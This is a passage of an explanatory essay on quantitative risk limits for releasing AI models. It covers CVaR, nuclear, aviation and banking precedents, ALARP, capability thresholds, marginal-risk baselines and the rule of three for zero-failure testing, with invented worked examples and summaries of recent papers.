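A company that minimises CVaR therefore in effect follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule with one particular set of plausible distributions. If it thinks it may have underestimated the probability of the worst outcomes by a factor of 20, it has a reason to use a tail level of 95%, and if it fears a factor of 100, it has a reason to use 99%.

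### Coherent risk measures

In the late 1990s, Philippe Artzner and three colleagues proposed four conditions for a sensible measure of risk, and called a measure coherent if it meets all four. An option that can never lose money must not have a positive risk. Doubling every gain and loss must double the risk. Adding a guaranteed gain of 10 must lower the risk by 10. The risk of two activities together must not exceed the sum of their separate risks, a condition called subadditivity.

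VaR fails the condition on combined risks. Suppose a company has two products, each with an independent 4% chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise no loss. VaR at 95% is 0 for each product. The chance that at least one fails is 7.84%, so VaR for the pair is 1,000. CVaR is 800 for each product and 1,032 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 1,600. Under a VaR limit, a developer could get a risky system approved by splitting it into parts that are assessed separately. A limit on the sum of the parts' CVaRs would prevent this.

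Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call VaR a risk measure because it does not meet all the conditions for coherence, and they compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. This seems too strong outside finance. A company may recover from one loss but not from one twice as large, in which case doubling the loss more than doubles the risk. Coherence also does little to settle the argument between expected value and maximin, because expected loss and the largest possible loss are both coherent. They are the two extremes of CVaR, which averages every case at a level of 0% and approaches the worst case as the level approaches 100%.

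### The invented company's choice

If the company only minimises CVaR at 95%, it holds back, because 0 is lower than 216 or 1,160. It would do the same at any level above about 67%. The benign outcome is not in the worst 5% of cases, so the company would hold back even if a benign release gained a million units. Minimising CVaR alone therefore has much the same defect as maximin.

A more sensible rule is to maximise expected gain among the options whose CVaR is below a cap. A cap of 250 rules out full release but allows restricted release, which has an expected gain of 26.6, and holding back, which has a gain of 0. The company therefore chooses restricted release, and its expected gain is 7.4 units lower than with full release.

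In Rockafellar and Uryasev's example, an investor does the reverse, setting a minimum expected return and then minimising CVaR. If the company did this with a minimum expected gain of 20, it would also choose restricted release.

The cap is a choice, just as the rule is. The company would hold back if the cap were below 216 and release to everyone if it were 1,160 or higher.

### Who sets the tail level

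The tail level matters just as much as the cap. The table keeps the cap at 250 and changes only the level.

| Level | CVaR, full release | CVaR, restricted release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 27 | Full release |
| 90% | 560 | 94 | Restricted release |
| 95% | 1,160 | 216 | Restricted release |
| 97.5% | 2,120 | 412 | Hold back |
| 99% | 5,000 | 1,000 | Hold back |

Raising the level from 95% to 96% changes the decision, because restricted release has a CVaR of 265 at 96%. A company that wants to release could therefore wait for the results and then pick a level that allows it. Fixing the level and the cap in advance would prevent this, but it would not show that either was right.

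There is no accepted way to choose the level, a general problem with CVaR that Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They note that in practice people follow a regulation or try several values and compare the results. Energy researchers, for example, often look at the worst 10% down to the worst 1%.

CVaR at 95% gives special weight to the worst 5% of cases as a group, but none to the very worst cases within that group. Suppose a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million chance and nothing else in the tail does any harm. CVaR at 95% is then 20 times the expected loss, so it ranks the options exactly as expected loss would. Someone who wants to be especially cautious about one-in-a-million events needs a much higher level, for which there will be much less data.

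CVaR also requires knowing the probability of catastrophe. With the chance of moderate failure fixed at 5%, full release meets the cap of 250 only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.05%, or one in 1,900. Restricted release exceeds the cap once that chance is above about 1.17%, which is again too close to 1% for tests to tell the two apart.

### What the average is over

A statement such as "CVaR at 95% is 216" means little unless the reader knows what the cases are. A case could be one answer to a given prompt, a prompt, a user, a whole deployment, or one of the company's beliefs about what the model is like. The invented table treats each possible deployment as a case, so its worst 5% contains the possible deployments that go badly.

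Suppose instead that the cases are a billion requests, one of which causes 5,000 units of harm while the rest cause none. The worst 5% now contains 50 million requests, so the catastrophe adds only 0.0001 units to CVaR, a negligible amount. CVaR over requests can therefore be low even when a disaster affects everyone.

Averaging over requests also hides failures with a common cause. The two models from the first section, one with independent failures and one with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw, have equal average failure rates, so CVaR over requests is the same for both. If each case is instead a whole deployment of a million requests, the average number of failures in the worst 5% of cases is about 3.5 for the first model and 20 for the second. This is an advantage over expected harm, which is the same for both models, but only if the company includes the hidden flaw among the possibilities.

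### Heavy tails and small samples

How much CVaR adds to VaR depends on how quickly large losses become rare. A standard model for slowly shrinking tails is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss above x is proportional to 1/x^k. A smaller k means a heavier tail. Losses beyond any threshold v follow the same distribution starting from v, and their average is v × k/(k − 1). So for k above 1,

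CVaR = VaR × k/(k − 1)

| k | CVaR as a multiple of VaR |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 11 |
| 1 or less | infinite |

Lowering k from 1.5 to 1.1 almost quadruples the multiple, yet the difference is hard to detect in data. At k = 1 or below, CVaR is infinite unless the analyst caps the largest possible loss, and the result then depends on the cap, as it did with Weitzman's theorem. For example, if k is 1 and the smallest loss is 1 unit, VaR at 95% is 20, while CVaR is about 112 if losses are capped at 2,000 and about 250 if they are capped at 2 million.

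CVaR estimates are also less reliable than estimates of an average from the same data, because they use only the results in the tail. Of a thousand test results, only 50 are in the worst 5% and 10 in the worst 1%. If the sample contains none of the worst failures, the estimate will be based on milder ones.

The invented decision shows how unstable this can be. Suppose that the company could simulate 100 independent deployments using the true probabilities, and apply the cap of 250 to the results:

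- There is a 37% chance that none of the simulations ends in catastrophe. Full release then appears to have a CVaR of 200 or less, and the company releases to everyone.
- There is another 37% chance of exactly one catastrophe, which leads to restricted release.
- In the remaining 26% of cases there are two or more, and the company holds back.

So in little more than a third of cases, the company would reach the decision that the true probabilities support. Running more simulations would help if the simulator used the true probabilities, but a real company does not know them. Extreme value methods extrapolate from milder failures to worse ones, which requires assumptions about the shape of the tail.

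### Training a model on its worst answers

AI researchers have mostly used CVaR to train or compare models, and in both cases the tail is much less extreme than the one that matters for catastrophe.

Liu and colleagues used CVaR for fine-tuning. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model trained on people's preferences scores a language model's answers, and training raises the average score, so very good answers can make up for harmful ones. An earlier 2024 method instead raised the average score of the worst answers, but developers had to choose the tail size before training. Liu and colleagues trained one model with an adjustable setting that lets users change the tail size without retraining.

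They trained it on the worst 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of answers, then tested it on percentages in between. One of the three tasks was to avoid harmful answers in 19 categories. The table shows the average scores of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers on that task. Higher scores are safer.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
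| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers without visibly harming the others. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, there may have been a trade-off. On the worst 20% of reviews, the model trained on the worst 10% scored 0.66, against 0.29 for the model trained on the worst 90%. On the worst 80% of reviews, it scored 0.79 against 0.89. Scores varied by about 0.25 between runs, so the 0.10 difference could be chance.

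These results come from a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, though the researchers also experimented with models of 2.8 billion and 8 billion. Automated scorers graded the answers, and human graders might disagree with them. The method takes the worst answers to each prompt and then averages over prompts, so the average can look good even when results on a few prompts are bad. A failure that happens once in 10,000 answers makes up only a thousandth of the worst 10%. The method seems useful for making bad answers less common, but it provides little evidence about failures that are already very rare.

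Users can also adjust the setting in the wrong direction, so Liu and colleagues recommend that companies restrict users in high-stakes fields to a validated range.

### Comparing models by their worst prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) used CVaR to compare 11 models on 901 prompts about socially sensitive subjects. Three AI judges scored each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. For each model, the researchers combined the scores into one number per prompt and averaged the worst 5%, about 45 prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest CVaR, at 1.69, and Llama 3.1 405B had the highest, at 8.40.

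In the published scores, no two models with similar average risk differ more than twofold in the tail, although the paper's abstract says this can happen. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have nearly equal averages (0.463 and 0.449), and their CVaRs (3.50 and 3.78) differ by 8%. Ranking all 11 models by average instead of CVaR only swaps these two.

Abhishek and colleagues suggest excluding every model whose CVaR is above a chosen limit, much like the invented company's cap. A CVaR limit of 4 would admit the same five models as a limit of 0.6 on the average, so on these prompts CVaR adds almost nothing to the choice of model. It may still be worth reporting, because the two measures could lead to different choices on a different set of prompts.

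The scores also do not estimate real harm. A model that refuses to answer can score well without being useful. The researchers also took only one answer per prompt. The prompt explained 26% of the variation in scores and the model explained 14%, so a different set of prompts might well produce different tails.

### A cap as an optional extra

The closest thing to the invented company's rule is a test for business agents from Scale AI, a data and evaluation company. Businesses rarely let an agent work alone, so Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, look for the cheapest arrangement of human oversight that is reliable enough. A business can add a limit on some measure of loss, and they name CVaR as one possibility. The business then chooses an arrangement using one set of cases and checks it on another.

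Their case study covers 16 agents and 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone developed a kidney injury after a scan. An agent gives an answer and a confidence level, and low-confidence answers go to a human reviewer, whom the researchers assume to be right 90% of the time. The target was 76% reliability. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. But Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to when it was wrong, so it had to send only 29.6% of cases to a reviewer to meet the target, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4.

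This helps a hospital decide how many reviewers it needs. But the target treats all wrong answers alike, whether they would cause extra paperwork or injure a patient. Chatrath and colleagues allow for the extra limit because they recognise that some businesses will need to consider severity. Using CVaR for that limit would require assigning a loss to each kind of mistake, and fewer than 40 of 750 cases would fall in the worst 5%.

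### The precedent in banking

Banks have gone further than AI companies. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes international standards that national regulators turn into rules. In its 2016 standard for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in prices, the Committee replaced VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5%. It made the change because VaR ignores the size of losses beyond the cut-off.

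Regulators chose a new level that kept requirements roughly the same in the ordinary case, rather than deriving one from a theory of how cautious a bank should be. If losses follow a bell curve, VaR at 99% is 2.33 standard deviations above the average loss and expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34. The change has more effect when tails are heavy, and for a Pareto loss with k = 2 the new measure is about 26% higher than the old one. Regulators could choose the level this way because they already had a rule to match, which AI regulators do not have.

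Banks also have far better data than AI developers. Prices change every trading day, so a bank can compare its model with about 250 results a year. Even so, supervisors use VaR to check the models, because it is easy to count the days on which losses exceeded a fixed amount. An average of extreme losses is harder to check because it depends on how large the losses were on a few unusual days. Years of price data can still fail to cover a new kind of crisis, but an AI developer may have no record of the losses it is most worried about.

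Banks and AI companies also differ in how they can prepare for losses. A bank with a higher expected shortfall must hold more capital to absorb them. An AI company could set aside money to compensate customers for ordinary failures, but no reserve would make up for a pandemic. For the worst outcomes, the company would therefore have to meet a CVaR limit before release.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that any frontier AI company or AI regulator has adopted CVaR as a rule for release decisions. A large part of the reason is probably the lack of data on losses. A developer can count harmful answers in a test, but to calculate CVaR for a whole deployment it would have to guess the probability and size of losses that nobody has observed, and the result would mostly reflect those guesses.

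## Setting a limit on acceptable risk

A regulator can set a fixed limit on risk and refuse any release above it. The cap on CVaR was a limit of this kind, but most industries use simpler ones. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), argues that everyone has a right to some level of protection, so a risk to individuals that is above the maximum and that nobody can reduce is unacceptable whatever the benefits. An expected-value rule has no such maximum, because a large enough gain can outweigh any finite risk.

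### What a limit can apply to

The simplest limit caps the probability of a specified harm. In the invented decision, full release and restricted release both have a 1% chance of catastrophe, so both meet a 2% limit and fail a 0.5% limit. Any limit on this probability treats them the same, even though the catastrophe causes a loss of 5,000 units under full release and 1,000 under restricted release. Such a limit gives a company no incentive to reduce the size of a catastrophe, unless the reduced harm would no longer count as a catastrophe.

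A limit on expected harm takes severity into account. If the regulator counts only losses, full release has an expected harm of 0.05 × 200 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 60, and restricted release has 11. A limit of 20 would therefore allow only restricted release. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets this kind of limit for commercial rocket launches. The expected number of public casualties can be at most 0.0001 per launch, or one per 10,000 launches. It also limits the risk to any one member of the public to one in a million per launch, since the few people living nearby could face a high risk even if the expected total is low.

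Under a limit on expected harm, a one-in-10,000 chance of one death counts the same as a one-in-100-million chance of 10,000 deaths. A regulator who thinks the second is worse can use a frequency-number (F-N) curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N. The regulator draws a limit line on the same chart, and the whole curve must stay below it. If the limit applied instead to accidents that kill exactly N people, a developer could divide one large risk into many small ones, each below the line.

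The same method works for the hypothetical decision, using its units of loss. Suppose the regulator allows a probability of at most 20/x for losses of x units or more, so that the limit for losses ten times as large is one-tenth as high.

| Loss of at least | Limit | Full release | Restricted release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| 200 | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 0.4% | 1% | 0% |

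Full release fails only in the last row, where a limit on the probability of "catastrophe" could not tell the two options apart.

The regulator must also choose the line's slope. If a system's risk ran exactly along this line, every tenfold increase in the largest possible loss would add about 46 units to the system's expected harm, so expected harm would have no upper limit as the largest possible loss grew. A regulator worried about losses with no clear upper bound therefore needs a steeper line for the largest losses.

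### Figures from other industries

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) quotes limits for American aviation and British nuclear power. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) compares American and French nuclear limits. The table adds HSE's figures for other risks in Britain.

| Where it applies | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
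| US aviation | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | A failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing |
| US nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core |
| US nuclear plants | 1 in a million per reactor-year | A large release of radioactivity |
| French nuclear plants | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year | Damage to the reactor core |
| British nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | Risk of death |
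| British workers | 1 in 1,000 per year | Death of any one worker |
| British public | 1 in 10,000 per year | Death of any one person from a risk that others impose |
| British industrial sites | 1 in 5,000 per year | An accident that kills 50 or more people |

These numbers are meaningful only with their units. A single aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would take more than 300,000 years to reach a billion flight-hours. Applying the aviation figure to each request to a language model would allow about two and a half catastrophic failures a day at ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025.

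The figures also apply to different stages of an accident. Core damage does not always release radioactivity, and a release does not always kill anyone, so the American core-damage figure does not mean that a one-in-10,000 chance of deaths is acceptable. An AI regulator would similarly have to choose whether to set its limit on a dangerous event, such as a model escaping its developer's control, or on the deaths that might follow.

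In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied (nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines), governments usually decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they meet the standard. AI companies have mostly done both jobs themselves.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit alone gives a company no reason to reduce a risk further once it is below the limit. British law gives companies a reason to go further by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes this as the overarching legal requirement on the companies it regulates.

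British regulators divide risk into three bands. For a member of the public, a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year is unacceptable. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators do not usually ask for further action. A risk between those figures is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the company must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The one-in-a-million figure also applies to workers, but their upper limit is one in 1,000.

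ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") can require a company to spend more on safety than ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify. In 2001, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so a measure that prevents 0.1 deaths on average would be worth about £100,000. A company that followed cost-benefit analysis would reject the measure if it cost £150,000. Under ALARP, the company would probably have to pay for it, because £150,000 is not grossly more than £100,000, though there is no fixed ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

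ALARP can change the invented company's decision if its risk is in the tolerable band and lost benefits count as a cost. Moving from full to restricted release lowers expected harm from 60 to 11, a reduction of 49, and lowers expected benefits from 94 to 37.6, a cost of 56.4. Expected value favours full release because the cost is larger than the reduction in harm. But it is only about 15% larger, which is not grossly disproportionate, so ALARP would favour restricted release. Holding back would remove the last 11 units of expected harm at a cost of 37.6, more than three times the reduction in harm, and regulators could reasonably disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate.

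Regulators can use the bands even when they have no numbers, according to *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*. HSE also demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows, particularly if the harm would be irreversible, and sometimes gives more weight to an accident's severity than to its likelihood. This makes ALARP more suitable for AI than a purely numerical limit, but it leaves much to the regulator's judgement. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies often misuse the numerical targets, even in industries with decades of data.

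Public opinion can also lead a government to regulate activities with a low measured risk. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, Britain began licensing companies that run such activities, although the record showed a low risk of death. HSE attributes this to the very high standard of care that people expect from organisations responsible for the young.

### Turning a risk limit into a capability limit

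AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds as more principled because they limit risk directly. For example, a company might say that its model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, but a company can at least test what a model can do.

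They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a particular model. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the risk thresholds, and that risk thresholds should guide decisions more directly if risk estimates improve.

An invented example shows how a company might convert a risk limit into a capability threshold. Suppose a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance that someone deliberately starts a pandemic. Ten groups try each year, and each has a 0.01% chance of succeeding without the model, for a total of about 0.1%. A model that doubles each group's chance adds another 0.1 points and reaches the limit, so the capability threshold is a doubling of the chance of success. The company can look for signs of such an increase in an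 uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without the model.

But if there are 30 groups, the model reaches the limit when it raises each group's chance of success by only a third, whereas with three groups it can more than quadruple each group's chance before reaching the limit. The capability threshold is therefore as uncertain as the estimate of the number of groups. An uplift study also cannot measure success rates near 0.01%, so it would have to measure progress on easier steps and assume that this carries over to the whole task.

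The conversion still seems worthwhile. The company has to write down its assumptions before it has a finished model to sell, which makes them harder to adjust in the model's favour. Outsiders can also dispute a specific number, such as the ten groups, more easily than a general statement that a capability is dangerous.

The assumptions behind a capability threshold can go out of date while the threshold stays the same. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds often neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. Releasing a model's weights is also riskier than hosting the model, even though its capabilities are the same. A company that uses capability thresholds would need to recalculate them when attackers, defences or the form of release change.

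### Risk tiers and a survey of experts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group, brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common standard. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025), which reports the results, proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm into tiers such as "acceptable", "risky", "dangerous" and "unacceptable", and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. A company would sort a system before training, then reassess it during training, before release and whenever its abilities or the threats around it changed.

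The tiers would use probabilities where they are available. In one example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. Where the estimates would be too uncertain, the company would compare the system with written scenarios of how harm might develop. If it couldn't do that either, it would use capabilities instead. Caputo and colleagues think the numerical approach suits hacking best, because small incidents will probably come before large ones and organisations already report attacks. They find the severity of losing control of an AI system much harder to estimate.

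A company could then work to a risk budget, choosing whichever safeguards bring the system into an acceptable tier at the lowest cost. A regulator could instead require particular safeguards whatever they cost. A risk budget encourages companies to invent cheaper safeguards, but it relies on good estimates of how much each one helps. A very capable system might belong in the unacceptable tier even with safeguards if attackers can remove them.

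*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts about these ideas in September and October 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 268 belonged to an expert network run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and 111 were other AI researchers. The 166 who took part came in similar numbers from universities, government, business and civil society. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

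| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| A lack of reliable risk estimates makes thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Companies should reduce risks in the middle band unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
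| Risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds | 0.56 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should lead to a strict decision, such as no deployment | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts liked the idea of risk thresholds but were neutral about making companies follow them strictly, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable. A threshold would then be a reason to examine a model more closely rather than a limit. The experts also only mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, the main use Koessler and colleagues recommend. On a closely related statement, people from business averaged −0.08 and everyone else averaged 0.70.

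Respondents preferred that panels of companies, governments, researchers and affected people set the thresholds (1.08), and mildly disagreed with leaving the decision to governments alone (−0.42). They somewhat supported basing AI limits on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more that such limits may not apply to AI (0.82).

The survey is two years old. Schuett and colleagues did not ask respondents whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this omission may have suggested that the answer was yes. Jonas Schuett also co-wrote the paper with Koessler, so the survey and that paper are not fully independent.

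### Which estimate has to be below the limit

Even if everyone agrees on a limit, they may not agree on whether a model meets it. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The company is 90% confident that the chance is 0.01%, but it has 10% credence (degree of belief) that the model has a hidden flaw, in which case the chance is 1%. The mean is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

| Figure | Chance of catastrophe | Result under a 0.1% limit |
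|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.01% | Pass |
| Mean | 0.109% | Fail |
| 95th percentile | 1% | Fail |

The company's model is probably ten times safer than the limit requires, but the company has not ruled out a risk ten times above the limit. A rule that requires only that the probability of catastrophe be below 0.1% would not settle a dispute between the company and a critic over whether the model complies.

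The median is hard to defend. It would still be 0.01% if the flaw made catastrophe certain, so it doesn't reflect the possibility that the company should worry about most. If regulators approved 1,000 models with the same estimates, they should expect about 1.09 catastrophes, whereas multiplying the median by 1,000 gives 0.1. But a company asked for its "best estimate" may well report the median or the most likely value, which are the same here.

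The mean is the better choice for a limit on probability, because it is the chance of catastrophe given everything the company believes. It is also the right figure for calculating expected harm. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose mean estimates for the safety goals it adopted in 1986.

The argument for the 95th percentile is that the public should not bear the consequences of the company's ignorance. Before it gets permission, the company should be 95% confident that the risk is below the limit. This seems reasonable, and it gives the company a strong incentive to investigate.

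But the 95th percentile can be less strict than the mean. Suppose the company has 96% credence in a 0.01% chance of catastrophe and 4% credence that catastrophe is certain. The 95th percentile is 0.01%, well below the limit, while the mean is about 4%, or 40 times the limit. Like VaR, the 95th percentile ignores how bad the cases beyond it are. A cautious regulator could require both figures to be below the limit.

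The result also depends on credences that nobody can measure precisely. In the original example, the model fails on the 95th percentile if the company's credence in the flaw is above 5%, on the mean if it is above about 9.1%, and on the median if it is above 50%.

Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers to allow for measurement error, with larger buffers where estimates are less reliable or the harm is more severe. A regulator that uses a buffer must still choose whether to compare the mean or the median with the limit. If the regulator divides the limit by ten, the median in this example still just meets the reduced limit, because the mean is 10.9 times the median. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies often leave out such margins.

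A model whose mean estimate exceeds the limit may still be safe. In the example, there is a 90% chance that the flaw is absent, in which case the model is well below the limit by any measure. It is therefore worth testing for the flaw before abandoning the model, provided that some test could find it.

### Many models, each below the limit

A limit on each model's risk does not limit the total risk from all models. Suppose every company obeys the limit, and 50 models each have an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 4.9% in a year and 39% over ten years.

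Aviation regulators faced a similar problem when they derived the limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for each catastrophic failure. They began with a target of one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems per 10 million flight-hours, assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could cause one, and divided the target by 100. The number 100 was arbitrary, but the calculation started from the total risk that passengers face.

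An AI regulator could likewise divide a limit on total risk among models. If society will accept a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe from all AI models combined, and there are 50 of them, each can have about 0.002%. The regulator then has to decide what happens when a 51st model appears, and whether a company with ten models gets ten shares. If it does, companies can get a larger share of the risk by splitting one product into several. If each company gets one share instead, a small developer gets as much as a large one with a thousand times as many users.

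Caputo and colleagues note that society bears the combined risk from all companies, while most discussion is about individual companies' policies. They want common methods so that governments can add up the risks. Simple addition would still miss harms that arise when systems interact, and it would overstate the chance of a catastrophe if many models shared a flaw.

The same problem arises within one model, which might stay within separate limits for hacking, biological weapons and loss of control while its total risk is too high. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies mostly judge each risk separately in their policies and say little about the total. Some other industries allow a company to offset a higher risk in one place with an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. Offsetting would be difficult for AI, because it is unclear how much less fraud would make up for a higher chance of a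 pandemic.

### A baseline that rises with each release

So far, the limits have mostly applied to absolute risk, the total risk a model poses. Companies increasingly look at marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline. For example, a model that repeats widely available information adds little risk, even on a dangerous subject. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider the marginal approach sensible in general, partly because the risk a model adds is easier to measure than its total risk.

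A limit on added risk doesn't cap the total increase if the baseline includes other AI models. Suppose a new model may add up to 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe, compared with what is already available. If twenty successive releases each add 0.09 points, they all pass, but together they add 1.8 points, 18 times the limit for a single release. If the baseline stayed fixed at the technology of 2023, the second release would fail because it would bring the total increase to 0.18 points.

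*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use. A company could therefore switch baselines without openly changing its limit.

A competitor's carelessness can also raise the baseline. By October 2025, at least six AI companies had safety policies that explicitly or implicitly compared their models' risks with those of competitors' models. Such a company might weaken its safeguards because a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones. Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly ask a regulator to relax its safety rules because another airline had killed more people. The company may also misjudge its rival's safeguards, which are partly secret.

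European transport regulators use a comparison that works in the opposite direction. A French principle known as GAMAB requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so the baseline can still move, but only toward greater safety.

How much risk a second dangerous model adds depends on how the harm occurs. *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory is equally careless, and accidents at the two are independent, the monthly chance of at least one pandemic rises to 1.99%. The second laboratory adds almost as much risk as the first, so the first laboratory's existence doesn't justify the second. The same is true of AI accidents, such as harmful medical advice, that become more common as more people use unsafe models.

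With deliberate misuse, however, a terrorist who already has one capable model may gain little from another that is equally capable. But two models with different strengths can be more useful together than either alone, and a company that tests only its own model would miss this.

A fixed baseline avoids the gradual build-up but can lead a regulator to block models with little effect on the total risk. Suppose a model that anyone can download has already added 0.5 points to the yearly risk. A new model that adds 0.01 points would fail a limit of 0.1 points above the 2023 level, yet blocking it would leave almost all of the risk in place. Nobody can recall the downloaded model, so a regulator that kept to the limit would have to reduce the total through defences outside the models, such as stricter checks on orders for dangerous biological materials.

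## What a record without failures shows

A company that finds no failures in its tests has shown that the failure rate is probably below some limit, but the rate may not be zero. The limit depends on how many tests the company ran and how closely they resembled real use.

### The rule of three

As in the first section, a model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests. To get a 95% upper confidence bound, the company looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

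(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 300 operations and no deaths can claim a death rate below 1%.

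| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The 95% confidence level describes how often the method works. If many models had a true failure rate of exactly one in a million, 5% of them would pass three million tests by luck. A company that tested 20 such models would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass, so it has to report how many it tested.

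The same test often rejects models that meet the claim. A model that fails once in two million requests is twice as safe as the claim requires, but it has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate of about one in 58 million. After one failure, a company can still support the claim by running more trials. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so 4.7 million trials with one failure support the same claim as three million with none. This works only if the company leaves the model unchanged, because fixing the fault creates a new model whose trials must be counted from zero.

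### What to expect from the next n uses

The upper bound is not the probability that the model is safe. To calculate that, the company needs a prior, which is a set of beliefs about the failure rate before testing. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The chance of n clean trials is then the average of (1 − p)^n over all those rates, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + m clean trials is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m trials are clean, given that the first n were:

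(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is about one half. After a million tests without a failure, there is therefore about an even chance that the next million uses will be free of failures, but only about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will be. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the same result for running time. By its formula, software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000.

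The uniform prior gives only a one-in-a-million chance that the failure rate is below one in a million, which nobody considering a release would believe. Other priors that statisticians use to express ignorance give different answers. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 100%, gives an upper bound of about 1.9/n and a 71% chance that the next n trials have no failures. A third prior, proportional to 1/p, gives no usable answer when there have been no failures.

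*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using real knowledge instead, partly because of these conflicts. It also warns that deliberately pessimistic estimates can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an old model has passed 30,000 tests and a new one has passed 300. The upper bounds on their failure rates are 0.01% and 1%, so a company that compares bounds will keep the old model, even if it has good reason to think the new one is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism grows when analysts combine probabilities. If ten parts of a system each pass n tests, adding their bounds gives 30/n. But the chance that all ten have clean records depends on the sum of their failure rates, so the correct bound on that sum is still 3/n.

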